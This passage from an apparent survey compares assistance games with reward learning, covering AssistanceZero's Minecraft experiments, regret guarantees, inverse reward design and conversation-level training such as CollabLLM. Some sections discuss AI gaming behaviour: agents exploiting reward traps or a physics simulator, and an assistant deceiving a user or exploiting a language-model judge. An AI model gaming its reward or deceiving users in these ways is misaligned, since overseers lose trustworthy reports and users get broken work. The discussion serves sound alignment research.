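To choose a move, the search runs 100 simulations during training and 20 in tests, about as many as an ordinary graphics card could manage in real time. Each simulation picks an assistant action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried, and draws a human action from the human-action head. It then works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint:

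$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here h is the history before the two actions, h′ is the history after them, and p̂ is the output of the goal head. The simulation continues until it reaches a situation that is new to the search. The value head then estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses that estimate to update the estimated value of every action that led there.

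Each action changes at most one block, so the probability of each block type at that location is enough to score the action, without summing over 10^400 houses. The goal head doesn't store the fact that a house has either a brick roof or a wooden one, but the network can revise its predictions for the whole roof when the person lays the first brick.

AssistanceZero, the most successful large-scale assistance algorithm, resembles reward learning in that one part estimates the goal and another acts on the estimate. But its goal head makes a new prediction after every simulated human action, whereas a reward learner's second module would use the current estimate throughout. If the person starts a brick roof in a simulated future, the search scores the assistant's next blocks on the assumption that the roof is brick. AssistanceZero can therefore assign value to a plan that waits to see what the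 person does, although it runs too few simulations to look far ahead.

Other tests help explain the improvement. The trained policy head did just as well without search at test time (80.2% of the house completed, again with 158 human actions), so the improvement didn't come from extra computation during the test. Adding a blueprint-prediction task to the best PPO variant reduced the share it built from 7.2% to 2.8%, so training a network to predict the blueprint wasn't enough either. PPO didn't use those predictions to plan, so this result fits the paper's explanation. But AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning with predictions.

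AssistanceZero also needed memory. Without it, the assistant built nothing useful, as one would expect when it has no record of what the person has done. The goal head also tended to overfit to the houses it was most recently trained on, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing the penalty reduced the assistant's share of the house from about 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlapped.

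### Simulating the builder

This training needs a simulated person, and an assistant that works well with the simulation may be useless to real people. *AssistanceZero* compares eight human models of three kinds. Two learned to maximise the reward by themselves, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates the noisily expert person of earlier sections. Another three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what real people did next. The data came from only 18 episodes with five people, who built alone in half the episodes and with an experienced Minecraft player as their assistant in the rest.

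The last three models used piKL, a tree search method that starts from the cloned policy. The simulated person looks for actions that earn reward but favours those a real person would be likely to take. A single setting controls the balance between the two, and the researchers chose a value at which the model built about as fast as real people.

The table shows how well each kind of model predicted people building alone (lower error is better) and how much of a house it finished when working alone. The cloned and piKL models are the versions that used all 18 episodes.

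| Simulated person | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. The cloned model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. PiKL predicted almost as well and built at a human pace.

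The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. This result is some of the best evidence that the choice of human model matters in a large assistance problem. It also counts against the noisily expert model that much of the theory uses.

The piKL person plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so she doesn't deliberately teach it. Any teaching in her behaviour has to come from the recordings of people who had a human assistant. The resulting assistant is therefore closer to a robot that takes people literally than to one that expects them to teach it, which is the safer choice according to Milli and Dragan's results.

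### Comparing it with imitation, and with a human expert

*AssistanceZero* mainly compares its approach with the early stages of the usual recipe for language models. As a stand-in for pretraining, the researchers generated 10,000 episodes with a cloned human model, removed the blueprints and trained a network to predict the person's next action. Used as an assistant, this network works like autocomplete and acts when its prediction has high confidence. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the network to imitate the experienced player who had assisted people in the recordings. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

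All the assistants in this table worked with the piKL person, who builds more of the house than the cloned person in the PPO experiments.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions, while the other two saved 4 or 5. The SFT assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, and more demonstrations might have made it more useful. But AssistanceZero's human model came from the same recording sessions, so the assistance game made much better use of a small amount of human data. It used the data to build a simulated person with whom the assistant could practise as often as necessary.

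The researchers give several reasons for not training a full RLHF assistant. RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, and with language models, raters compare single replies to the same conversation. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, so a rater would often have to decide whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. The researchers also cite evidence that SFT alone can come close to RLHF in language models.

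Training in an assistance game beat autocomplete and imitation in this environment, but the experiment doesn't show that it would beat RLHF. The difficulty with single actions doesn't rule out RLHF, because raters could have compared clips of two assistants helping to build a house, just as Christiano and colleagues had raters compare short clips of behaviour in 2017.

A comparison with RLHF would also have to account for where the reward comes from. The Minecraft researchers wrote the reward function by hand, and only the blueprint was unknown to the assistant. The task suited assistance because the assistant only had to find out what one person wanted on one occasion, whereas developers use RLHF to learn what good help is in general.

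In a test with real people, sixteen participants each built one house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the SFT assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert. The researchers balanced the order of these four builds across participants, because people get faster at building a house they have built before. Participants weren't told which kind of assistant they had, and they rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

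| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Sixteen people is a small sample, but the result matters because the assistant had trained entirely with simulated people. The assistant was still clearly less helpful than the expert.

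### What an efficient learner can guarantee

There is no guarantee that the assistant in the Minecraft experiments is close to optimal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that two players, Alice and an assistant, repeat many times. In each round, Alice has a goal θ, which can change between rounds, and takes one action. The assistant sees her action but not her goal, then takes its own action. Both receive the same reward r.

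They measure the pair's performance by its *assistance regret*, which compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same T rounds:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H_t, \pi_t; \theta_t)$$

If α were 1, the learners would be compared with the full reward of the best pair. For the 63% target mentioned earlier, α is 1 − 1/e. If the best pair would earn 10 a round, the learners' long-run average reward is guaranteed to reach about 6.3.

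With ten possible goals and five actions each for Alice and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of deterministic policies. The algorithms avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each of Alice's actions. Alice picks the item that best suits her goal, so the algorithms only need to choose the menu. A new item adds less to a menu that already has many good ones. This property is called *submodularity*, and when it holds, efficient methods can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best choice.

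A better guarantee would require solving a problem that is probably intractable. Suppose Alice can send only two signals, and each dish the robot can make would satisfy several of her possible goals. The pair must find the two dishes that together satisfy the most goals. This is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, where it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in assistance games unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Particular games may still be much easier than the worst case.

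The players also have to coordinate without a central planner. Alice runs the planning algorithm herself and carries out her half of the plan, while the assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each of her actions. The pair's regret is at most the planner's regret plus what the assistant loses while adapting to each change of plan. The pair therefore benefits if Alice rarely changes what her signals mean and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. The agreed code mentioned earlier reduces the regret because it lets her tell the assistant the new plan directly.

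These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The assistant can be fairly generic, but Alice has to follow a prescribed algorithm that few people would follow in everyday life. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the original game. Each round is a single exchange, so the model can't represent making a crust now and asking about the filling later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a fixed goal as an open problem.

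The guarantees also assume that nothing the players do affects Alice's later goals. If an adversary chose each goal after seeing the previous rounds, then in some games with two signals, any pair of learners would fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they played. With ten signals, the shortfall is at least 41%. Even without an adversary, the guarantees no longer apply if Alice gets tired of whatever the robot has just served, because her goals then depend on its actions.

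### Solving the game in one round of reasoning

Another approach is to look for assistance games that are easy to solve. Lazarski and Fisac do this with the block-building game from earlier, in which the person wants shape A or shape B. Their method starts with a person who acts as though alone and a robot that interprets her actions on that assumption. It then works out how a person would act if she expected that robot, and how a second robot should interpret this new behaviour. The method stops at the second robot, which is the one people would use.

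This gives an optimal pair if the game is *action-separable*, which requires two conditions. Each goal must have its own signals, none shared with another goal, and signalling must lose no reward compared with playing alongside a robot that already knows the goal. The second condition excludes the office-supplies game, where the person gave up 0.02 of reward to be understood. When both conditions hold, the robot learns the goal from one action and no longer has to plan under uncertainty. The running time then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times each player's number of actions. The algorithm first checks the conditions and reports when they fail.

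The theorem assumes perfectly reliable players, and the signals can be fragile when people are less reliable. Suppose the robot thinks A has a probability of 0.2, and each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. If the person expects a fairly noisy literal robot (with a reliability of 1), she has a clear reason to prefer the right signal, and with k of about 7 she gives it 95% of the time. If she expects a much more reliable robot (10), she expects it to almost certainly build B whatever she does, so her choice of signal hardly matters to her. She would then need a k of more than 1,000 to signal as consistently. The method therefore models her as expecting a noisy robot, even though the real one isn't noisy.

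Lazarski and Fisac also claim that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. They call it *corrigible* because, whatever it believes at the start, the person can steer it to any goal it considers possible. They argue that corrigibility is valuable even if the robot's model of the person is wrong, because the robot responds more to what she does. They are partly replying to Milli and Dragan, who found that robots expecting to be taught were less accurate with real people.

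The block game shows what each side gets right. Suppose again that A has a probability of 0.2, and that the person makes no mistakes. If she wants B but works as though alone, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot takes this to mean A. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Works as though alone | 80% | 60% |
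| Signals deliberately | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than half of people signal deliberately. But people who want A can never get it from the literal robot, while anyone who learns the pragmatic robot's signals can get either shape. The case for control is therefore strongest when people use a robot long enough to learn how it responds. This control covers only the goals on the robot's list and does not replace an off switch. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in this two-shape example, without human participants, so it is unknown how quickly people would learn the signals.

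### Why so few people used assistance games

Lawrence Chan led the work on people who are still learning their own preferences and co-wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In 2026, he concluded that assistance formalisms had never really caught on because they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the system and people's uncertainty about what they want isn't explicitly modelled. He also thinks assistance formalisms weren't very fruitful as theory, and that researchers had good reason to largely abandon reward-learning formalisms in general.

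He had run into the practical problem himself. When people don't know their own preferences, the robot has to hold beliefs about their beliefs, and the exact solvers of the time scaled very badly. Instead of using them, his team trained a recurrent network with PPO, which worked for choices among a few options. PPO with memory then failed completely in Minecraft, so his pessimism about complicated settings was reasonable.

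AssistanceZero is the best evidence against that part of his judgement. University researchers trained a useful assistant for a problem with 10^400 possible goals, and it helped people it had not trained with. But its network is tiny compared with a language model's, its reward function was easy to write by hand, and its human model had to imitate only one kind of activity. The paper sketches how to train language models in the same way but doesn't try it, so it doesn't refute Chan's point about large models.

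His verdict on the theory is harder to test. The 2026 results answer questions that had been open for years, such as how well an efficient learner can do in a repeated assistance game. But one result requires Alice to run a prescribed algorithm, and the other requires her to find signals she can send without any loss. Neither gives a developer a method for helping an ordinary user with a long task.

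## Ways to use reward learning and assistance together

A developer can use ideas from assistance games without solving a full one. She can fix part of the goal before deployment and let the system learn the rest in use. She can also have the system help her while she is still writing the reward. Researchers have tried several such combinations, some of which change ordinary reward learning very little.

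### Treating a written reward as evidence

The smallest change is to keep the reward function but treat it as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular test environments in mind and adjusts it until the robot behaves well in them. The finished reward is good evidence about what she wants in those environments, but it may be no evidence about anything they left out.

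He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same human model. If the designer's true reward parameters are θ, the probability that she writes the reward w after testing it in environments M₁ to Mₙ is

$$P(w \mid \theta, M_1, \dots, M_n) \propto \exp\Big(k \sum_{i} R\big(\xi(w, M_i);\, \theta\big)\Big)$$

Here ξ(w, Mᵢ) is what a robot does in Mᵢ if it maximises w, and k again measures how reliably she picks the better option. She is the same noisily expert person as in earlier sections, now choosing among reward functions instead of pies.

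Suppose the designer's test kitchens contain no nuts, and she writes a reward that ignores them. In Alice's kitchen the robot finds ground almonds. Using them would speed up making the crust, which is worth 1, but the robot starts with a 10% belief that nuts are dangerous to the customer, in which case using them would also do harm worth −20. Because no test kitchen had nuts, the designer was equally likely to write this reward whether or not they are dangerous, so the belief stays at 10%. Using the almonds is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (20 − 1) = −1 on average, so the robot leaves them alone. A robot that took the written reward literally would use them.

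Now suppose one test kitchen did have almonds, and the designer had to choose between a reward that ignores nuts and one that forbids them. With k = 1, she ignores nuts 73% of the time if they are harmless, and about six times in a billion if they are dangerous. When the robot sees that she ignored them, the probability it assigns to nuts being dangerous drops below one in a billion. That is far too confident if she wrote the reward without watching what the robot did in that kitchen, so this method also depends on an accurate model of the human.

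The 2017 experiments used grid maps on which lava appeared only after the designer had written her reward. A robot that planned for the worst of the plausible rewards went around the lava, while one that maximised the written reward would cross it. But the cautious robot learns nothing more once it is in use. It would also avoid anything new that scored badly under some plausible reward, even something harmless and useful.

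In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan have the robot look for these gaps before deployment. Designers normally write a reward, run into a case where it fails, revise it, and repeat. Here, the robot proposes the next test environment. This is a POMDP in which θ is hidden, the robot's actions are proposals, and each revised reward is an observation. The robot can therefore plan around the designer's future revisions, much as an assistance policy plans around Alice's future answers.

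The robot should earn high reward after deployment, but it doesn't know which environments it will meet then. In He and Dragan's method, it instead maximises information gain, looking only one revision ahead. This is a rough substitute because information gain can favour questions whose answers wouldn't change what the robot does, as the blueberry question showed.

They tested the method on a simplified self-driving car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the method found better rewards than proposing random roads or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful roads looked easy, such as a fairly empty one with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

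Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards from the assisted process led to the fewest violations on average. In several of the cases the experts rated most worrying, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a developer who searched only for rule violations would not have found these cases.

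The method also partly addresses the problem of missing features. A designer who sees a failure can add a feature, and the robot then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with the new feature included. But the method needs a simulator whose environments resemble the real ones, and it must solve a planning problem for every pair of possible reward and candidate environment. With 1,000 possible rewards and 100 candidate roads, that is 100,000 planning problems for one proposal.

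The robot assists the designer but not the passenger. This is still reward learning by the definitions used so far, because all the feedback arrives before deployment and the designer's answers don't change anything on the road.

### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

A cheaper way to be cautious is to trust a high reward less when the evidence for it is inconsistent. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

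$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

where μ is the average of several learned estimates of the action's value, σ_m is how much those estimates disagree, and σ_h is how much human annotators disagree about the reward. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in the experiments and λ is 2, so the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If a pie has an estimated value of 10 and both disagreements are 1, its score is 3.3. It loses to a pie worth 4 that nobody disputes.

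When values are negative, disagreement raises an action's score. An action with an estimated value of −10 and the same disagreements scores −3.3, so it ranks above an undisputed action valued at −5. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly cover only actions with positive or zero value.

The main tests use a grid with traps that give a misleadingly high reward. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times. Three methods that are cautious in other ways did no better than the standard learner.

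A comparison on a smaller grid shows which part of the method matters.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard learner | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

So measuring uncertainty isn't enough if the system still maximises the same reward. But the annotators in these tests are simulated, and one is five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement points to the traps by construction. Real raters can all make the same mistake. If they all see a nice crust and miss the burnt base, σ_h is zero and the formula applies no discount.

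The agent's true return was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the standard learner. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns in the paper, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. The evidence that the agent avoids traps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does the task well.

In a test with a simulated walking robot, the discounting agent's return stayed near 110, while other methods reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploiting the physics simulator, because a separate policy with a penalty for jerky movement averaged about 108. The method also takes two to three times as much compute to train.

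In inverse reward design the agent keeps a belief about what the designer wants, while in this method it keeps only a measure of how much its estimates disagree. This gives the agent a reason to avoid a pie the estimates disagree about, but no reason to ask Alice about it, because the score doesn't depend on what she might say. Singha also suggests that an agent could decline to act when its uncertainty passes a threshold. This would be closer to assistance if the agent then handed the decision to a person.

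### Using reward learning to supply the prior

An assistance policy can reduce its uncertainty by asking and watching, but it has to start with a prior over θ and a reward function that specifies how good each outcome would be for each θ. Reward learning could supply both the prior and the reward function.

*AssistanceZero* tests part of this division of labour, since its goal predictor acts as a learned prior over houses. But the researchers wrote the reward for each blueprint by hand, and most tasks would require learning the reward too.

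She could do so by telling raters what each customer wanted and having them compare recordings of robots at work. A reward model given both the wish and the recording would learn what good service looks like for each wish. Only the reward model would see the wish during training, so the robot would still have to find out that Alice wants cherry, but it would already have learned that she doesn't want the base burnt. None of the experiments described so far has used this kind of reward model in a large assistance solver.

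Any overconfidence in the learned reward model carries over to the assistant that uses it. Suppose a robot learns from earlier customers that 98% of people want apple and 1% each want blueberry and cherry. Alice, an unusual customer, says "cherry", and the robot assumes her answers are 90% reliable. By Bayes' rule, it still believes she wants apple with probability 84%, so it bakes apple. With an even prior, it would have baked cherry. A reward model that fits its data too closely could therefore make an assistant ignore clear instructions, even if the assistant does everything else correctly.

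The prior can also come from what people have already done to their surroundings. On TalkRL, Shah described his work on preferences implicit in the state of the world. A robot enters a room and sees an intact vase on a table. It knows that vases break easily and can't be repaired, so the intact vase suggests that somebody has been taking care of it. The mathematics is close to that of inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot sees only the present state and not the actions that led to it.

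Inferring preferences from the state of the world gives the robot a sensible prior before it has met anyone, as long as it understands how the world works. But it also leads the robot to interpret neglect as indifference. Shah's example is that a robot looking at how food moves around the world might conclude that Western countries care a great deal about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding others. He said people might not have wanted the robot to learn this, but that it is in some sense accurate if you go by actions. The inferred preferences are therefore better used as a starting point than as a final answer, so that the people concerned can still correct the robot.

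### A recipe for language models

The conclusion of *AssistanceZero* outlines how developers could train a language model in an assistance game, as a replacement for RLHF.

1. Treat each message as an action. The user and the model take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.
2. Collect a large set of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. Each description is one possible θ.
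3. Build the human model by prompting a second language model to act as someone with one of these tasks. Real chat data could be used to fine-tune it.
4. Start each practice conversation by drawing a task. Show it to the simulated user and hide it from the assistant.
5. When the conversation ends, have another language model read the task description and judge whether the assistant completed the task. Train the assistant on that score.

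For a coding assistant whose θ is a set of tests, running the tests would replace the judge in the last step.

The recipe changes two incentives. First, the assistant gets its score at the end, so asking a question that leads to a better result ten messages later can raise its score, which often isn't possible when raters score one reply at a time. Second, the assistant gains nothing by convincing the simulated user that a broken program works if the program then fails the tests. If some tests are hidden from the user, the assistant also has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

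The claim about deception is weaker when the judge is a language model. The judge is a learned proxy for the true reward, so the assistant can exploit its mistakes, as policies do with any reward model. The researchers claim only that the assistant would have less incentive to deceive, because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would have information about the task. Tests are harder to exploit, but they cover only what someone thought to test.

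The paper leaves the recipe as future work, but other researchers have since built systems with many of the same parts, usually without calling them assistance games.

### Training over whole conversations

Scoring whole conversations matters most when several things are unclear at once. Suppose Alice asks a language model for a program and leaves four details unspecified. The model guesses each detail correctly 60% of the time. The program is worth 1 if all four are right and 0 otherwise, and each question the model asks her subtracts 0.1 for taking up her time.

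| Questions asked | Chance that the program is right | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |

A model that considers only its next question will never ask one, because the first question slightly lowers the value, but a model that considers the whole conversation will ask all four. A rater who sees only the first reply will also struggle to see the benefit of asking, since one question achieves little on its own.

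*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest published system to the recipe. During training, a language model that knows the task plays the user. To score a reply, the researchers simulate how the conversation might continue after it, then rate these continuations on how well the task went, how much text the user had to deal with, and how interactive the assistant was. The assistant learns to prefer replies whose continuations score well.

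*CollabLLM* reports 18.5% better task performance than its baselines on average across three kinds of task, including writing documents, and 46.3% better interactivity as judged by language models. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. These two figures are more convincing because they come from real people and because the extra questions didn't make the conversations longer overall.

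In *CollabLLM*, as in assistance, the value of a reply depends on what the user will say next, which is the feature of assistance that reward learning most clearly lacks. *CollabLLM* also has a hidden goal and a single policy that both asks and acts. It drops the explicit belief over θ, so nobody can inspect the model's estimate of what the user wants. It also adds a reward term for being interactive, which an assistance game doesn't have, so a model trained this way could learn to ask questions because judges like them.

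*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) comes closer to judging a clarifying question by the value of its answer. The researchers took questions that people interpret in different ways. For each possible reply, they simulated what users with different interpretations would say next and checked whether each user got the right answer. They then trained the model to prefer replies that led to right answers. Compared with preferences based only on the conversation so far, this improved a combined measure of correctness and completeness by 5% and made the model 3% more accurate at deciding whether a question was needed.

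The gains are modest, and the simulation covers only one question and one answer, so it can't test long plans such as the one in the table. But the method fits easily into ordinary RLHF, because developers still collect preferences and train on them, and only the basis for each preference changes. The trained model then behaves more like an assistance policy, which is consistent with Shah's distinction between training and behaviour.

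Both studies train with simulated users, which again raises a problem from robotics. On TalkRL, Shah explained why agents that excel after training with copies of themselves may still cooperate badly with people. In a competitive game such as chess, a copy will exploit any weakness, so the agent has to fix it. When two copies share a reward, they can maximize it using habits that no human partner has, so they have no incentive to learn to work with anyone else.

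A language model that practises with another language model could end up the same way. A simulated user might answer every question patiently and in full, while Alice ignores the third question and changes her mind after the fourth. Shah thinks an agent trained with a varied group of real people for a million episodes would cooperate well with people, but nobody can collect that much human data. People are also hard to imitate by adding random noise to an artificial partner, because they differ from one another and change as they learn.

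He and his colleagues proposed a partial check that takes little effort, borrowed from software engineering. Developers write down situations that rarely come up in training but have an obvious right action, then see what the agent does. Alice's note that says "cherry, please" would make a good test. An assistant that fails such a test isn't robust, but one that passes may still not be.

### Helping without inferring a goal

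It is also possible to help someone without estimating θ. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens later. In its simplest form it is the mutual information between her action and a later state s₊:

$$I(a^H;\, s_+ \mid s)$$

In the version of the pie with a deadline, a plain crust leaves all three fillings possible. If Alice is equally likely to name each one and the robot does as she says, her answer determines which pie she gets, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With a sweet crust, she gets apple whatever she says, so her empowerment is zero. The robot therefore makes the plain crust, as the best assistance policy does, without any belief about fillings.

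Developers don't have to learn a reward beforehand. The assistant learns how the person's actions relate to later states without ever learning her goal. Earlier methods for estimating empowerment worked only in small environments. Myers and colleagues estimate it with learned representations of states and actions. They report better results than earlier methods on small artificial tasks and also apply theirs to a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together.

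Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can choose between, not how much she cares about them. If the robot can preserve either Alice's choice of three fillings or her choice of ten almost identical plates, it preserves the plates, because that choice gives 3.32 bits and the fillings give only 1.58. Mutual information also stays the same if the robot consistently swaps her answers, baking apple when she says cherry and cherry when she says apple. Alice could learn the swap and still get what she wanted, but a robot that considered what she meant would not swap them in the first place.

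The method also requires the assistant to see what the person does, and giving one person more influence can leave others with less. The method seems most useful early in a task, when the assistant knows almost nothing about the goal and can easily close off options by mistake. Turner and colleagues' formula for delayed specification also keeps options open, but weights them by how likely they are to matter. A designer with even a rough prior would probably do better with that formula.

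### What the research programmes would do next

Researchers who study these methods disagree about which missing piece matters most. Stuart Russell thinks it is the connection between behaviour and preferences. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, to start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and to treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The assistance game formally models these principles for one person and one machine.

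Russell's programme would fund work across AI, psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience on how preferences produce behaviour. This is hard partly because people's actions belong to long chains of plans. Someone writing a newsletter hasn't just calculated that this is better than becoming a firefighter, and a machine that assumed she had would draw absurd conclusions. Requests also depend on beliefs. If Alice asks for a coffee, she probably thinks a café is nearby, so if the nearest one is a hundred miles away, the robot should check with her before setting off.

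The programme also has to deal with more than one person. If every assistant served only its owner, Harriet's assistant might make Ivan late for a meeting because Harriet was going to be late too. If assistants served everybody equally, they might all leave to help people in greater need, and nobody would buy one. Russell doesn't claim to have solved this. He is more optimistic about getting companies interested, because a system that learned its owner's preferences well, such as when to hold meetings, would be worth a lot of money.

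Shah agrees with much of the book but doubts that people can build a sufficiently accurate model of themselves. He grants that uncertainty might let people correct the model's mistakes as they appear, though he isn't sure that would be enough. He also thinks that powerful systems might come from learning alone, without the conceptual advances that Russell expects. A trained system might then pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, and a better formulation of the goal wouldn't fix that.

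*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) focuses on improving feedback. Its central proposal for hard tasks is *recursive reward modelling*, in which people use AI systems trained on easier tasks to help them evaluate work on harder ones. For example, if raters can't see the base of the pie, another system would inspect it and tell them what it finds.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) later tested this idea by training a model to critique code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving mistakes that language models had made naturally. The model also invented some problems, though teams of people and models invented fewer. The next question for this programme is whether such help still works when the critic and the system under review share the same blind spots. The programme's results would also be useful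 for assistance, since the language-model recipe relies on a judge.

Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) proposes research on when reward learning should be expected to work at all. This includes proving how much each kind of feedback reveals, how wrong a model of the human can be before the learned reward becomes useless, and how to measure the distance between two rewards. The results on wrong discount factors came from this line of work. The obvious next step is to find out whether the worst cases in those proofs are common with real people, because designers of both reward learning systems and assistance policies can't tell from the theorems alone which errors to fix first.

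Shah wants AI systems to reason as assistance policies do, and told TalkRL that he would keep pushing for this at DeepMind. He gives a lower priority to algorithms for the assistance formalism itself. On this view, developers can use any training method that works, and should check whether the resulting system asks questions when it ought to, waits when waiting is useful, and starts helping before it knows everything.

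His view would be easier to judge after a fair comparison of training methods, and a competition Shah helped design suggests how to run one. Teams received Minecraft tasks described in plain words, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, with no reward function. They could use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or handwritten code, and aimed to do the tasks well with little computing power and little human feedback. The winners relied on more than 80,000 labelled images and a lot of hand engineering, and a team with a more general learning method finished close behind.

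A similar test for assistants would give each team the same amount of human time. One team could spend it rating whole conversations for RLHF, and another building the simulated users that the assistance recipe needs. New people with vaguely described tasks would then work with both assistants, and the organisers would score the finished work against what each person had privately written down at the start.
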